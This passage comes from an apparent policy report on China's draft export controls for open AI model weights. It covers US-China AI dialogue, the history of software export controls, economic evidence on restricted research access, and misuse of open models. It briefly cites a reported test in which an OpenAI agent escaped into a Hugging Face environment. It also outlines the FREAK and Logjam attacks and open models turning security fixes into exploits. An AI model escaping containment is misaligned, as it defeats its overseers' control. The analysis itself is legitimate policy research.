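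In this example, open weights greatly improve the checks made after publication but don't help with the check made before it, which is the only one that can prevent a dangerous release. The ban itself would also prevent independent researchers from accessing the models of greatest concern, regardless of export law.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are far from such an agreement. But during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

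On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The system would let the two countries flag incidents that threaten national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

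It accepted within the week. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. In the fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits and promised the next session by November. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

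The incident channel carries only what the other side chooses to report, so it is not a form of verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each government would tell the other. Open weights could make some reports easier to check. If an incident involved a downloadable Chinese model, American experts could run the same file and see whether it behaved as Beijing described. Chinese experts could not do the same for most of the leading American models, which are closed. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two governments should keep talking, citing a report that an OpenAI agent escaped into a Hugging Face environment during a test. If Washington had reported that incident through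 the channel, Beijing would have had to rely largely on OpenAI's account.

China published its draft export controls three weeks after the Washington summit. The commerce ministry said one aim was to keep AI under human control, as Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. So Beijing was presenting limits on exporting large models as a safety measure while it was discussing safety with Washington.

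Bessent came closest to the subject of model access in a speech on 10 November, when he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Sharing methods is a modest step, since each country could learn how the other tests its models without seeing any of them. It would still be useful, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on capability until both sides agree on how to measure it.

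At the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Such an agreement would be very hard to verify by any of the methods above. Even if inspectors had a military model's weights, they could not tell from them whether an officer had approved an attack.

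Tsinghua CISS warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments bring their policies closer to their stated aims. It adds that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The measures they have announced so far would not give either country a right to inspect the other's models, so American officials who want to look inside a Chinese model currently depend on its developer to publish the weights.

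## What past controls on software did to security research

No government has yet cut foreign researchers off from a major family of open-weight models, so the best evidence about what would happen comes from older restrictions. Since the 1990s, security researchers have worked under government limits on encryption programs, hacking tools, code-hosting accounts and reports of software flaws. Some of the effects are well measured, but many of the best-known claims are testimony from opponents of the rules or predictions about rules that never took effect.

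### American controls on cryptography

In the 1990s, the United States treated encryption software much as it treated weapons. Exporting it required a licence, and posting it on the internet counted as export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. Officials judged each application by whether the export suited national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer a case to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge the final decision in court.

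Other software was exempt from the rules if it was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already on sale abroad, but these exemptions did not cover encryption software. Printed encryption code was exempt, so a professor could mail a book containing a program to London but needed a licence to mail the same program on a floppy disk.

Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written Snuffle, a short program that turned an unregulated hash function into a regulated encryption method, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for the code, a description of it in English and even his academic paper, but it dropped the claim about the paper after he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held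 that the rules unconstitutionally restrained speech and that scientists had been "effectively chilled".

The evidence for that chilling effect was mostly sworn statements. One author told the court he had censored his own work because he feared breaking the rules, and another had faced a criminal investigation for putting encryption software online. These statements deserve some weight, but nobody counted how many papers cryptographers decided not to publish.

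The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein's remaining claims failed in 2003 because the judge found he lacked standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

Meanwhile, some development had moved abroad. *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (Keromytis, 1999) states that everyone who worked on the cryptography in OpenBSD, a free operating system based in Calgary, did so outside countries with restrictive laws. FreeS/WAN, a project to encrypt internet traffic on Linux computers, did most of its work in Canada. It also refused all code from American citizens and residents, even small bug fixes, according to its *Cryptography Export Restrictions*. Americans could still report bugs on the public mailing list, but someone else had to write the fixes.

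Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in a survey eighteen months earlier. They judged these products about as good as American ones on average. An industry group that wanted looser rules paid for part of the survey, which had no comparison group. The internet was growing quickly, so foreign companies would have made more encryption products anyway. The German company Brokat is better evidence. It got into internet banking by selling stronger encryption than German banks could obtain in American browsers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory group's estimate that Brokat had half the European market.

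In January 2000, the government gave up most of the controls on public code. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let authors post source code on the internet without review if they emailed the bureau the code's web address by the time of posting. They didn't have to check who downloaded it. This rule is quite close to the automatic licence in China's draft, although an American author only had to notify the government. Eleven years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) did the equivalent for object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly.

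FreeS/WAN still refused American code. In December 2001, an anonymous critic complained that this was holding back encryption on Linux. The project's founder replied that the government had changed the rules voluntarily and that no binding court decision stopped it from changing them back (Gilmore (2001), in *FreeSWAN & US export controls*). The critic pointed out that a German encryption project accepted American contributions, so others evidently judged the risk differently.

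Bernstein's case offers little legal protection to people who want to download weights. The judges ruled only on source code, which people write and read, and expressly left object code, which weights more closely resemble, undecided. They also said they were protecting Bernstein's right to speak, not the right of foreigners to hear him. An American developer might use a similar argument against a rule that banned it from publishing a model, but a researcher in Toronto who wanted a Chinese model could not.

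### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

The clearest measured harm from the cryptography controls appeared fifteen years after the government relaxed them. To sell browsers and servers abroad in the 1990s, American companies had built in a weaker "export-grade" mode with keys of at most 512 bits. Many servers still supported that mode in 2015, because nobody had removed it. An attack called FREAK exploited this in four steps:

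1. The attacker gets between a browser and a website, for instance on a café's wireless network.
2. When the browser asks for a secure connection, the attacker changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which a bug in the browser causes it to accept.
4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

Step 4 cost about 100 dollars by 2016, according to Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*.

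Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet on the day researchers announced the attack and found that 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys. The share was 6.5 percent a week later and 1.8 percent a year later. Green (2015) pointed out in *Attack of the week* that the vulnerable sites included those of the White House and the National Security Agency.

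Logjam, announced two months after FREAK, attacked a different way of agreeing on a key. The browser and the server use a public prime number p and a public number g. Each picks a secret number, a or b, and they exchange gᵃ mod p and gᵇ mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. Both can then calculate the shared key:

K = gᵃᵇ mod p

An eavesdropper has to recover one of the secret numbers, a or b, and most of that work depends only on the prime p. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computation for that prime, the team could break each connection in about 70 seconds. Among the million most popular sites, 8.4 percent of those with secure connections were vulnerable to the attack.

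These numbers measure harm to ordinary users, not the amount of research the controls prevented. Export versions could also appear among models. A Chinese developer that wanted to avoid the draft's thresholds could publish a smaller version for foreigners and keep the full one at home. Foreign testers would then measure the export version, and anyone who applied their results to the full model could be badly wrong. The smaller model wouldn't weaken the full one in the way that export-grade keys weakened secure connections, though, because that harm arose from a single system having to support both weak and strong keys.

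### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use technology to control. In December 2013, its 41 members added systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", along with the technology needed to develop it. They wanted to reduce sales of spyware to governments that would use it against their critics. Each member then had to write the controls into its own law.

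The American draft, published in the Federal Register (2015) in May 2015, required a licence for every destination except Canada and allowed almost no exceptions. It covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Officials would by default deny a licence for anything that supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker has not yet fixed.

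A senior official soon offered a narrower reading, under which researchers could freely find and study vulnerabilities but developing and testing exploits for them was restricted, according to Threatpost. That distinction is hard to apply because researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) recounts that the Commerce Department published answers to 32 frequently asked questions, which only prompted more objections.

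Most of these objections were predictions. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that the rule would directly affect his work. Members of Congress warned that it could slow the disclosure of vulnerabilities (Defense Daily's *Congressman, Industry and NGOs Warn U.S. Cyber Proposals on Wassenaar Too Broad*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, came closer to reporting an observed effect when it cited a student's dissertation as an example of academic research that the vague wording had already chilled (Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal*).

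Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), however, argued that the controls did not restrict researching or even selling exploits. The group had campaigned against the spyware trade and had its own reasons to defend the rule. But if its reading was right, much of the alarm came from poor drafting more than from the controls themselves.

The best-documented effect came from Japan, which had already put the controls into law. At the hacking contest Mobile Pwn2Own, researchers break into phones in front of judges, and the sponsor buys the exploits and reports the flaws to the manufacturers. An exploit shown in Tokyo might cross several borders within days. In September 2015, the computer company HP withdrew as sponsor of that November's contest, blaming the complexity of getting licences "real-time". According to SC Media's *HP pulls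 sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, HP had spent more than 1 million dollars researching the rules. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar*, the organiser, Ruiu (2015), called the contest the first real research casualty of the new wording and looked for other sponsors.

The contest recovered before Wassenaar's members had agreed on any exemption for researchers. In *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017*, Childs (2017) announced more than 500,000 dollars in prizes for that autumn's event in Tokyo and expected it to be the largest mobile edition yet. The new sponsor had either obtained any licences it needed or decided that it needed none, so the controls had made the contest harder to run but not impossible.

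After the objections, the United States withdrew its draft and tried to renegotiate the controls (Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). It largely failed in 2016, but in December 2017 Wassenaar members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" (The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017)). Katie Moussouris, a security expert who took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that the industry could "breathe easier".

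The exemption covers only researchers who discuss a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it. Two universities that privately exchange an exploit only to study it would need another exemption. Publishing the exploit never needed a licence, because the controls exclude information in the public domain. China's draft creates the same odd incentive by treating an open release more leniently than a private copy for one safety institute.

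### GitHub and the sanctioned countries

GitHub, an American company, runs the main website where programmers store and share code. In July 2019 it began restricting accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Users there lost access to their private projects and paid services but could still use public projects. GitHub based the restrictions on where people lived or were located, not on their nationality, and let users appeal if it had flagged them by mistake.

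Developers complained that they had lost access to their own code overnight. GitHub's chief executive replied that the company understood the law to forbid advance warning. In January 2021, GitHub announced that the US Treasury had licensed it to offer its full service in Iran, after about two years of work on the application. Syria and Crimea remained restricted.

The evidence about research is thin. The complaints are credible, since GitHub confirmed the restrictions, but they came from programmers of all kinds and don't show how much security work stopped. The case matters for open weights because Hugging Face, like GitHub, is an American company that has to follow American sanctions. If the US government placed full sanctions on a Chinese developer, Hugging Face might remove its models to be safe, even if the law still allowed Americans to study copies they already had.

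### China's rules for its own researchers

The last case involves China, whose government has now proposed controls on weights. Until 2017, Chinese teams were among the strongest at foreign hacking contests. Benincasa's *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024), an ETH Zurich study, found that their share of the prize money at Pwn2Own, the main contest, rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 79 percent in 2017. They stopped coming in 2018, after Beijing decided that researchers should not take their discoveries to contests abroad. The organisers confirmed that rule changes in some countries had prevented participation.

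The results of the spring contest in Vancouver show a sharp fall:

| Year | Prize money paid | Flaws bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $833,000 | 51 |
| 2018 | $267,000 | 12 |
| 2019 | $545,000 | 19 |

The Chinese withdrawal probably explains much, but not all, of the drop. The 2017 event, the contest's tenth anniversary, was unusually large, and the number of entries varies from year to year. Other teams made up some of the loss by 2019. The Chinese researchers kept working. In November 2018, many of them competed in a new contest in Chengdu, the Tianfu Cup, where one won $200,000 for breaking into an iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws two months later. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that Chinese state hackers had used the same exploit against Uyghurs before the fix.

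Vulnerability-reporting rules that followed in September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists. The ban on sharing flaws abroad still lets researchers warn a product's foreign maker, which is the most useful way to share them.

The ministry soon showed that it also expected companies to report flaws to it promptly. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported Log4Shell, one of the most serious software flaws of the decade, to the American foundation that maintained the affected software. The rules allowed this, but the ministry had not been promptly told too. It suspended a partnership with the division for six months as a result, which other companies will have noticed.

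Studies of the 2021 rules have mostly examined what the Chinese state gained from them. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) traced how the ministry passes reports to other bodies, including the civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-day exploits and that the new rules were a likely reason, though the link to the rules is an informed inference. It is much harder to find out how many flaws Chinese researchers now keep from foreign colleagues, because there is no record of reports that were never sent.

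### Caution and delay

In several cases, people gave up more than the rules required. FreeS/WAN refused bug fixes for years after the government had freed public source code, and HP abandoned a contest that another sponsor ran under the same controls. These examples became known because they were extreme, so they overstate how cautious people were on average. Still, they suggest that a Chinese developer's lawyers might hold back a model the ministry would have allowed, particularly after what happened to Alibaba.

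Relief for researchers also tended to come late.

| Control | Start | Relief | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cryptography rules | In force when Bernstein sued in 1995 | January 2000 | At least 5 years |
| Wassenaar intrusion software | December 2013 | December 2017 | 4 years |
| GitHub's limits in Iran | July 2019 | January 2021 | 18 months |
| China's curb on foreign contests | 2018 | None known | Over 8 years so far |

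An encryption method from 1995 was still worth studying in 2000, but researchers would learn very little about current AI from a model they could first download four years after its release. As written, China's draft improves on these precedents because it provides for open releases from the start.

In the three cases where relief came, powerful companies wanted it. American software firms were losing sales to companies like Brokat, nearly all of the security industry opposed the Wassenaar draft, and GitHub had Microsoft's backing. Chinese AI companies also want foreign users, and the October draft seems to reflect some of their requests. If they decided that closed models were more profitable, foreign safety researchers would lose their most useful allies in Beijing.

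### Software is cheap to rewrite

Controls on software were easier for researchers to get around than controls on weights would be. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages. In 1997, supporters of PGP, a much larger encryption program, got around the American rules by legally exporting its code as a set of printed books. More than 70 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and corrected the errors by hand. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes and would take about a billion pages to print as text at 3,000 characters a page.

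A foreign group also could not build its own version of a restricted model, as Canadian programmers did with encryption. By the estimate given earlier, Qwen3.8-Max took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train. One chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 14 million hours for that. At a rental price of 2 dollars an hour, the training would cost about 28 million dollars, not counting salaries, data and failed attempts. No university security group could pay that much, though a large company could.

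Past software controls probably understate what researchers would lose if they could no longer get the weights of a particular model. Two programs that correctly follow the same encryption standard can replace each other, so the world lost little when Canadians wrote one instead of Americans. But researchers studying a particular model couldn't replace it with another of the same size and ability, even if they had the money to train one. Past controls are a better guide to research that needs only some capable model, since other countries can supply those, as they once supplied encryption.

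## What past limits on data and materials did to science

The evidence on software controls is mostly testimony, because nobody counted the research that would have happened without them. Economists have tried to make that count for other things that scientists need, including gene sequences, laboratory mice and foreign journals. They look for a case in which access changed for some scientists or materials but not for others, and use the unaffected group to estimate what would have happened anyway. With counts of papers, the effect is

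E = (T₁ / T₀) / (C₁ / C₀)

where T is the number of papers that use the affected material, C the number that use similar but unaffected material, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the change. Suppose papers on the affected material rise from 100 to 117 a year while the others fall from 100 to 90. Then E is 1.17 / 0.90 = 1.30, so better access raised the number by 30 percent, although a simple before-and-after count would show only 17. The method gives a wrong answer if the two groups would have drifted apart anyway.

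### Genes and mice

The Human Genome Project, a public effort, posted genes online within 24 hours of sequencing them. Its commercial rival Celera published a draft genome in 2001 but attached contract terms to 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research. Commercial users needed a licence, and drug companies reportedly paid between 5 and 15 million dollars a year for the database. The terms stopped mattering for each gene once the public project had also sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

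Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the Celera genes with others that the public project had sequenced in the same year. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, and 2.1 for each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

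Part of that gap is unrelated to access, because the public project deliberately started with some genes of known medical interest. Williams therefore also followed each gene over time and found that research on it increased when Celera's terms lapsed. The cleanest test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would fall into, so the timing was close to random. Once both groups were free, the yearly number of papers evened out, but scientists still knew less about the genes freed later. The results fit a model in which an extra year of restriction led to the loss of a year of research that scientists never made up.

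Across these tests, Williams estimates that the terms reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent. That is a large effect, given that the terms lasted two years at most and formally exempted academics. The exemption may have been too vague to reassure them. One scientist did not know whether the ban on redistribution prevented her from sharing the data with her own graduate students.

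A study of laboratory mice examined restrictions that bound academics directly. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on OncoMice, which carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and on Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can switch a gene on or off in a single tissue. DuPont demanded licences and a share of the income from later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that let non-profit researchers use the mice on simple terms. NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* shows that DuPont kept its commercial rights.

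*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared the 130 papers that introduced the affected mice with 2,041 papers on mice that the agreements did not cover. Scientists who use a particular mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations are a reasonable measure of use. After the agreements, annual citations to the affected papers rose by 30 percent relative to the others. The increase was 22 percent in the first three years and 43 percent after that.

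The increase was also larger where the old restrictions had been tighter. Citations rose by 47 percent for Cre-lox mice, which had been very hard to get, and by 27 percent for OncoMice, which laboratories had been sharing informally. This pattern suggests that access caused the increase, although only 28 of the papers concerned Cre-lox mice. Aghion (2016), in the lecture slides *Économie de la science*, adds a test for whether the affected mice had already been gaining popularity and finds that they had not. With that test included, the initial jump falls to about 15 percent, and the increase then grows by about 5 percent a year.

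The journal version of the study, by Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016), found no fall in the number of new engineered mice, even though easier access might have made developing them less rewarding.

### The scientific break of 1914

Celera's genes and DuPont's mice became easier to get, whereas a download restriction would take away access that researchers already have. The best-measured loss of access began with the First World War, which split the leading scientific countries into two camps. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but by 1917 it took about 500 days. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies until 1926.

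Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent, relative to research from the scientist's own country. Most scientists probably left out the new papers because they hadn't seen them, not out of hostility, since they kept citing enemy research from before the war. Scientists in neutral countries did not cut their citations to foreign work.

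Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had depended on the enemy's best research with fields that had depended on research at home. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany. Before the war, 32 percent of their citations to leading research went to the enemy camp, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. Both groups lived through the war in the same country, so the draft, grief or shortages are unlikely to explain a difference between them. The estimates imply that the biochemists published 33 percent fewer papers a year after 1914, relative to the biologists.

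The result held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they accounted for combat and deaths in each country. Scientists who had depended on the top 1 percent of foreign research lost about twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3 percent. They had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

### Closures since 2023

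More recent restrictions are closer to the Chinese draft in legal form, but their effects are much less well studied. They also differ in who made the decision.

| Restriction | Who decided | Who lost access | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNKI, April 2023 | A Chinese company, citing national data rules | Subscribers outside mainland China | Most academic journals |
| NIH data, April 2025 | US government | Institutions in six countries | Data that NIH publishes without controls |
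| Twitter, 2023 | The company alone | Researchers everywhere who couldn't pay | Small samples, for a fee |

In March 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, told foreign universities that from 1 April they would lose access to dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data, citing new Chinese rules on sending data abroad. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank reports based on open Chinese sources, including some from CSET, had helped persuade Beijing to limit foreign access to such data. If that is right, foreign studies of Chinese models could also provoke restrictions, particularly if they embarrass a developer or reveal something with military uses.

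Scholars abroad could still read journals and might find a missing dissertation by travelling to a Chinese library. No study seems to have counted how many projects ended. The limits came partly from national rules and partly from a company's choice, because CNKI's managers decided how cautiously to interpret those rules.

From 4 April 2025, the NIH barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data, which include genetic and health records from volunteers. The rule shut out some of the world's most active biomedical researchers. The NIH had negotiated easier access to mice in the 1990s, but these data posed a risk that mice did not, since a hostile government might misuse Americans' genetic records.

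The ban depends on where the institution is, so a Chinese doctoral student in Boston can keep working with the data but a former classmate in Shanghai can't. Chinese groups could turn to other collections, such as the UK Biobank, which was still accepting Chinese applicants when the rule took effect. As with CNKI, there is no good measurement yet of what these groups lost.

From 2021, Twitter, now called X, let approved academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. In 2023 it ended free research access, without any government order, and offered a $100 monthly plan limited to 10,000 posts. The cheapest plan for large users reportedly cost $42,000 a month, which few research grants could cover.

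The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends researchers' access to platforms, surveyed its field that September. Reuters reported that researchers had cancelled 30 projects and moved 27 to other platforms, while 47 had stalled and another 47 continued. The coalition had campaigned against the change, and researchers with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Some projects also stall every year for other reasons. The survey is good evidence that the closure stopped some projects, but it can't establish how much social media research declined overall.

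### Who loses most

Newcomers gained most from the mouse agreements. Murray and colleagues separated citations by whether the paper's last author, usually the head of the laboratory, had cited that mouse before. Citations from last authors who had not rose by 38 percent. Those from earlier users rose by 13 percent, which could have been chance. Similarly, citations rose by 27 percent from institutions that had not used the mouse before and by 13 percent from those that had. The research also became more varied. Articles with keywords new to research on that mouse became more common, while those with familiar keywords did not. So a restriction may do most of its damage to people who have not yet started, and such people rarely appear in a survey of halted projects.

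Access to satellite images followed a similar pattern for poorer institutions. The American Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972, but in the late 1980s a private operator charged up to about $4,400 per image and restricted sharing. The price later fell to about $600, and since 2008 the images have been free online. Downloads then rose sharply, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*.

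*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) matched about 24,000 papers based on Landsat images to almost 3,000 places they studied. Matching by place helps because some places attract more research than others regardless of image prices. Lower prices and looser sharing rules substantially increased the number and quality of papers. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited most, and newcomers often studied neglected regions near their homes.

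Computers and internet connections also improved in those years, which would have helped poorer scientists anyway. The size of the Landsat effect is therefore harder to estimate than the effect of freeing one group of genes a year before another. Still, a price of 4,400 dollars per image very likely kept poorer scientists out.

The evidence from 1914 seems to show the opposite. Scientists with above-average publication records lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest in absolute terms, but they had also produced more before the war. Relative to prewar output, the less productive scientists lost more. A restriction may therefore reduce science's total output mostly through its effect on leading researchers, while doing more damage to the typical career of a less established researcher.

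Newcomers would be better off with model weights that have already been released than they were with DuPont's mice, because a laboratory that holds a Qwen model under the Apache licence can give anyone a copy without asking Alibaba. But if Beijing stopped open releases and allowed only private licences for new Chinese models, well-connected institutes could negotiate for copies, while a small university would have little to offer in return.

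Poorer institutions may lack the hardware to work with satellite images or large models, even when access is free. *Satellite Remote Sensing of Alpine Vegetation Dynamics* credits cloud services such as Google Earth Engine with lowering that barrier, since scientists can analyse the images without storing them. NDIF offers a similar service for open models.

### Switching subjects or stopping

When researchers lose access to data, some stop their projects and others switch to another source. By the coalition's count, about half of the Twitter projects had stopped at least temporarily, and fewer than a fifth had moved to another platform. The count came only months after the closure, so some of the stalled projects may have found another source of data later.

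Williams could not tell whether scientists who avoided Celera's genes did less research or studied other genes instead. Surveys of biomedical researchers that Williams cites found that limited access to materials, data or software changes the projects they choose. More research on other genes may therefore have offset some of the 20 to 30 percent loss. The 33 percent loss among American biochemists is less open to this objection because the figure is based on a scientist's papers in leading journals, whatever their subject.

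Switching from Qwen to Gemma does little harm to general research on how models work. But if enough researchers switch, Chinese models will receive less scrutiny, and their users will bear the risk, even though the total amount of safety research stays the same. A count of all AI safety papers would not show this decline, just as a count of all genetics papers would not have shown the neglect of Celera's genes.

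### Applying the results to model weights

These studies support a forecast about weights only if several things are true of both, and the match is uneven.

For a restriction to affect research, researchers must need the restricted data or material itself, as they clearly needed the mice. Only some AI safety research requires model weights, so an average effect for the whole field would mean little.

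The restriction must also actually obstruct researchers. China's draft would grant licences for open releases automatically, which would leave foreign researchers in a position more like that of mouse researchers after the NIH agreements than before them. The measured losses would become relevant if the ministry started refusing licences or if caution led developers to stop releasing weights. Celera's vague exemption suggests that unclear rules can cause such caution, though in China's case the developer would be the one unsure of what is allowed.

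Copies made before a restriction offer researchers some protection, as earlier downloads of Qwen and Kimi would. An Apache licence does not require users to delete their copies, but researchers may have to delete other kinds of data. Those with controlled NIH data must destroy it when the approved project closes, and in 2023 Twitter told some universities to delete the data they had collected unless they paid for a new contract.

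But the evidence from 1914 suggests that old copies help only to a limited extent. Scientists on both sides still had the enemy's prewar journals and went on citing them, yet their output fell because they lacked the newest research. This is the closest parallel to a cut-off of new weights, at least for researchers who need the latest models.

The parallel also overstates the likely damage. The war interrupted journals, conferences, letters and visits at once. Under the Chinese draft, Moonshot could still publish a technical report on a model whose weights it withheld, and foreign researchers could read the report, query the model and meet its developers. Iaria and colleagues measured the effects of losing access to knowledge, whereas weights are closer to a research material, such as a mouse. A biochemist who can't obtain a new strain of mouse can still learn from the paper describing it,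 but can't run experiments that require the mouse.

Researchers could not learn what a Celera gene did by studying a different gene. The comparison with genes therefore fits research on a particular model better than general research, which can use other models instead.

Papers and citations are fair measures of activity, but the value of safety research can lie in a single finding. Losing one paper that would have revealed a serious flaw in a widely used model could matter more than losing a hundred others. Losing many papers could also matter very little if they would all have reported results from the same benchmark on another model. None of the four studies measured anything like accidents avoided.

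Studies of past limits on data and materials give good reason to expect that a real cut-off would reduce research on the affected models and keep some newcomers out. Their percentages can't be applied to open-weight models, because they come from particular fields, restrictions and comparison groups.

If China began to refuse licences for models above 2 trillion parameters, economists could properly measure the effect on AI research by comparing work on those models with work on Chinese models just below the threshold, before and after the change. Counts like the one by Dong and colleagues, which recorded the models used in tens of thousands of papers, would supply the baseline. The comparison would have to account for hardware, because so few laboratories can run the largest models that there might be too little research on them to show a fall.

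## The safety case for restriction, and exemptions for research

Lost research is a cost that a government might reasonably accept if a restriction prevented enough harm. The safety argument for restricting downloads has four premises:

1. Criminals and hostile states can misuse capable open-weight models.
2. They can remove the models' safeguards.
3. Developers can't take back a release.
4. A national limit on downloads would keep dangerous users from getting the models.

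Current evidence supports the first three fairly well, at least for cyberattacks, but the fourth only in part.

### Misuse and the gap to the frontier

Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox provides some of the clearest evidence of how an open model could help a criminal. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that each attack took about $1,000 of computing. Just by getting a victim to load a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

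Open models are also cheap to use for attacks. In UK AISI's July 2026 tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what these models could do to a well-defended company.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity are similar. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, but warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that closed models had made that spring. One open model had done so by December. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos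 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

Defenders can use the months in between. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected security teams, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this argument, but the repaired software is still a benefit.

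The same gap limits what a restriction can achieve. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can reserve these abilities for benign users. If that is right, restricting downloads can delay attackers from getting these abilities but can't permanently prevent it.

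### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

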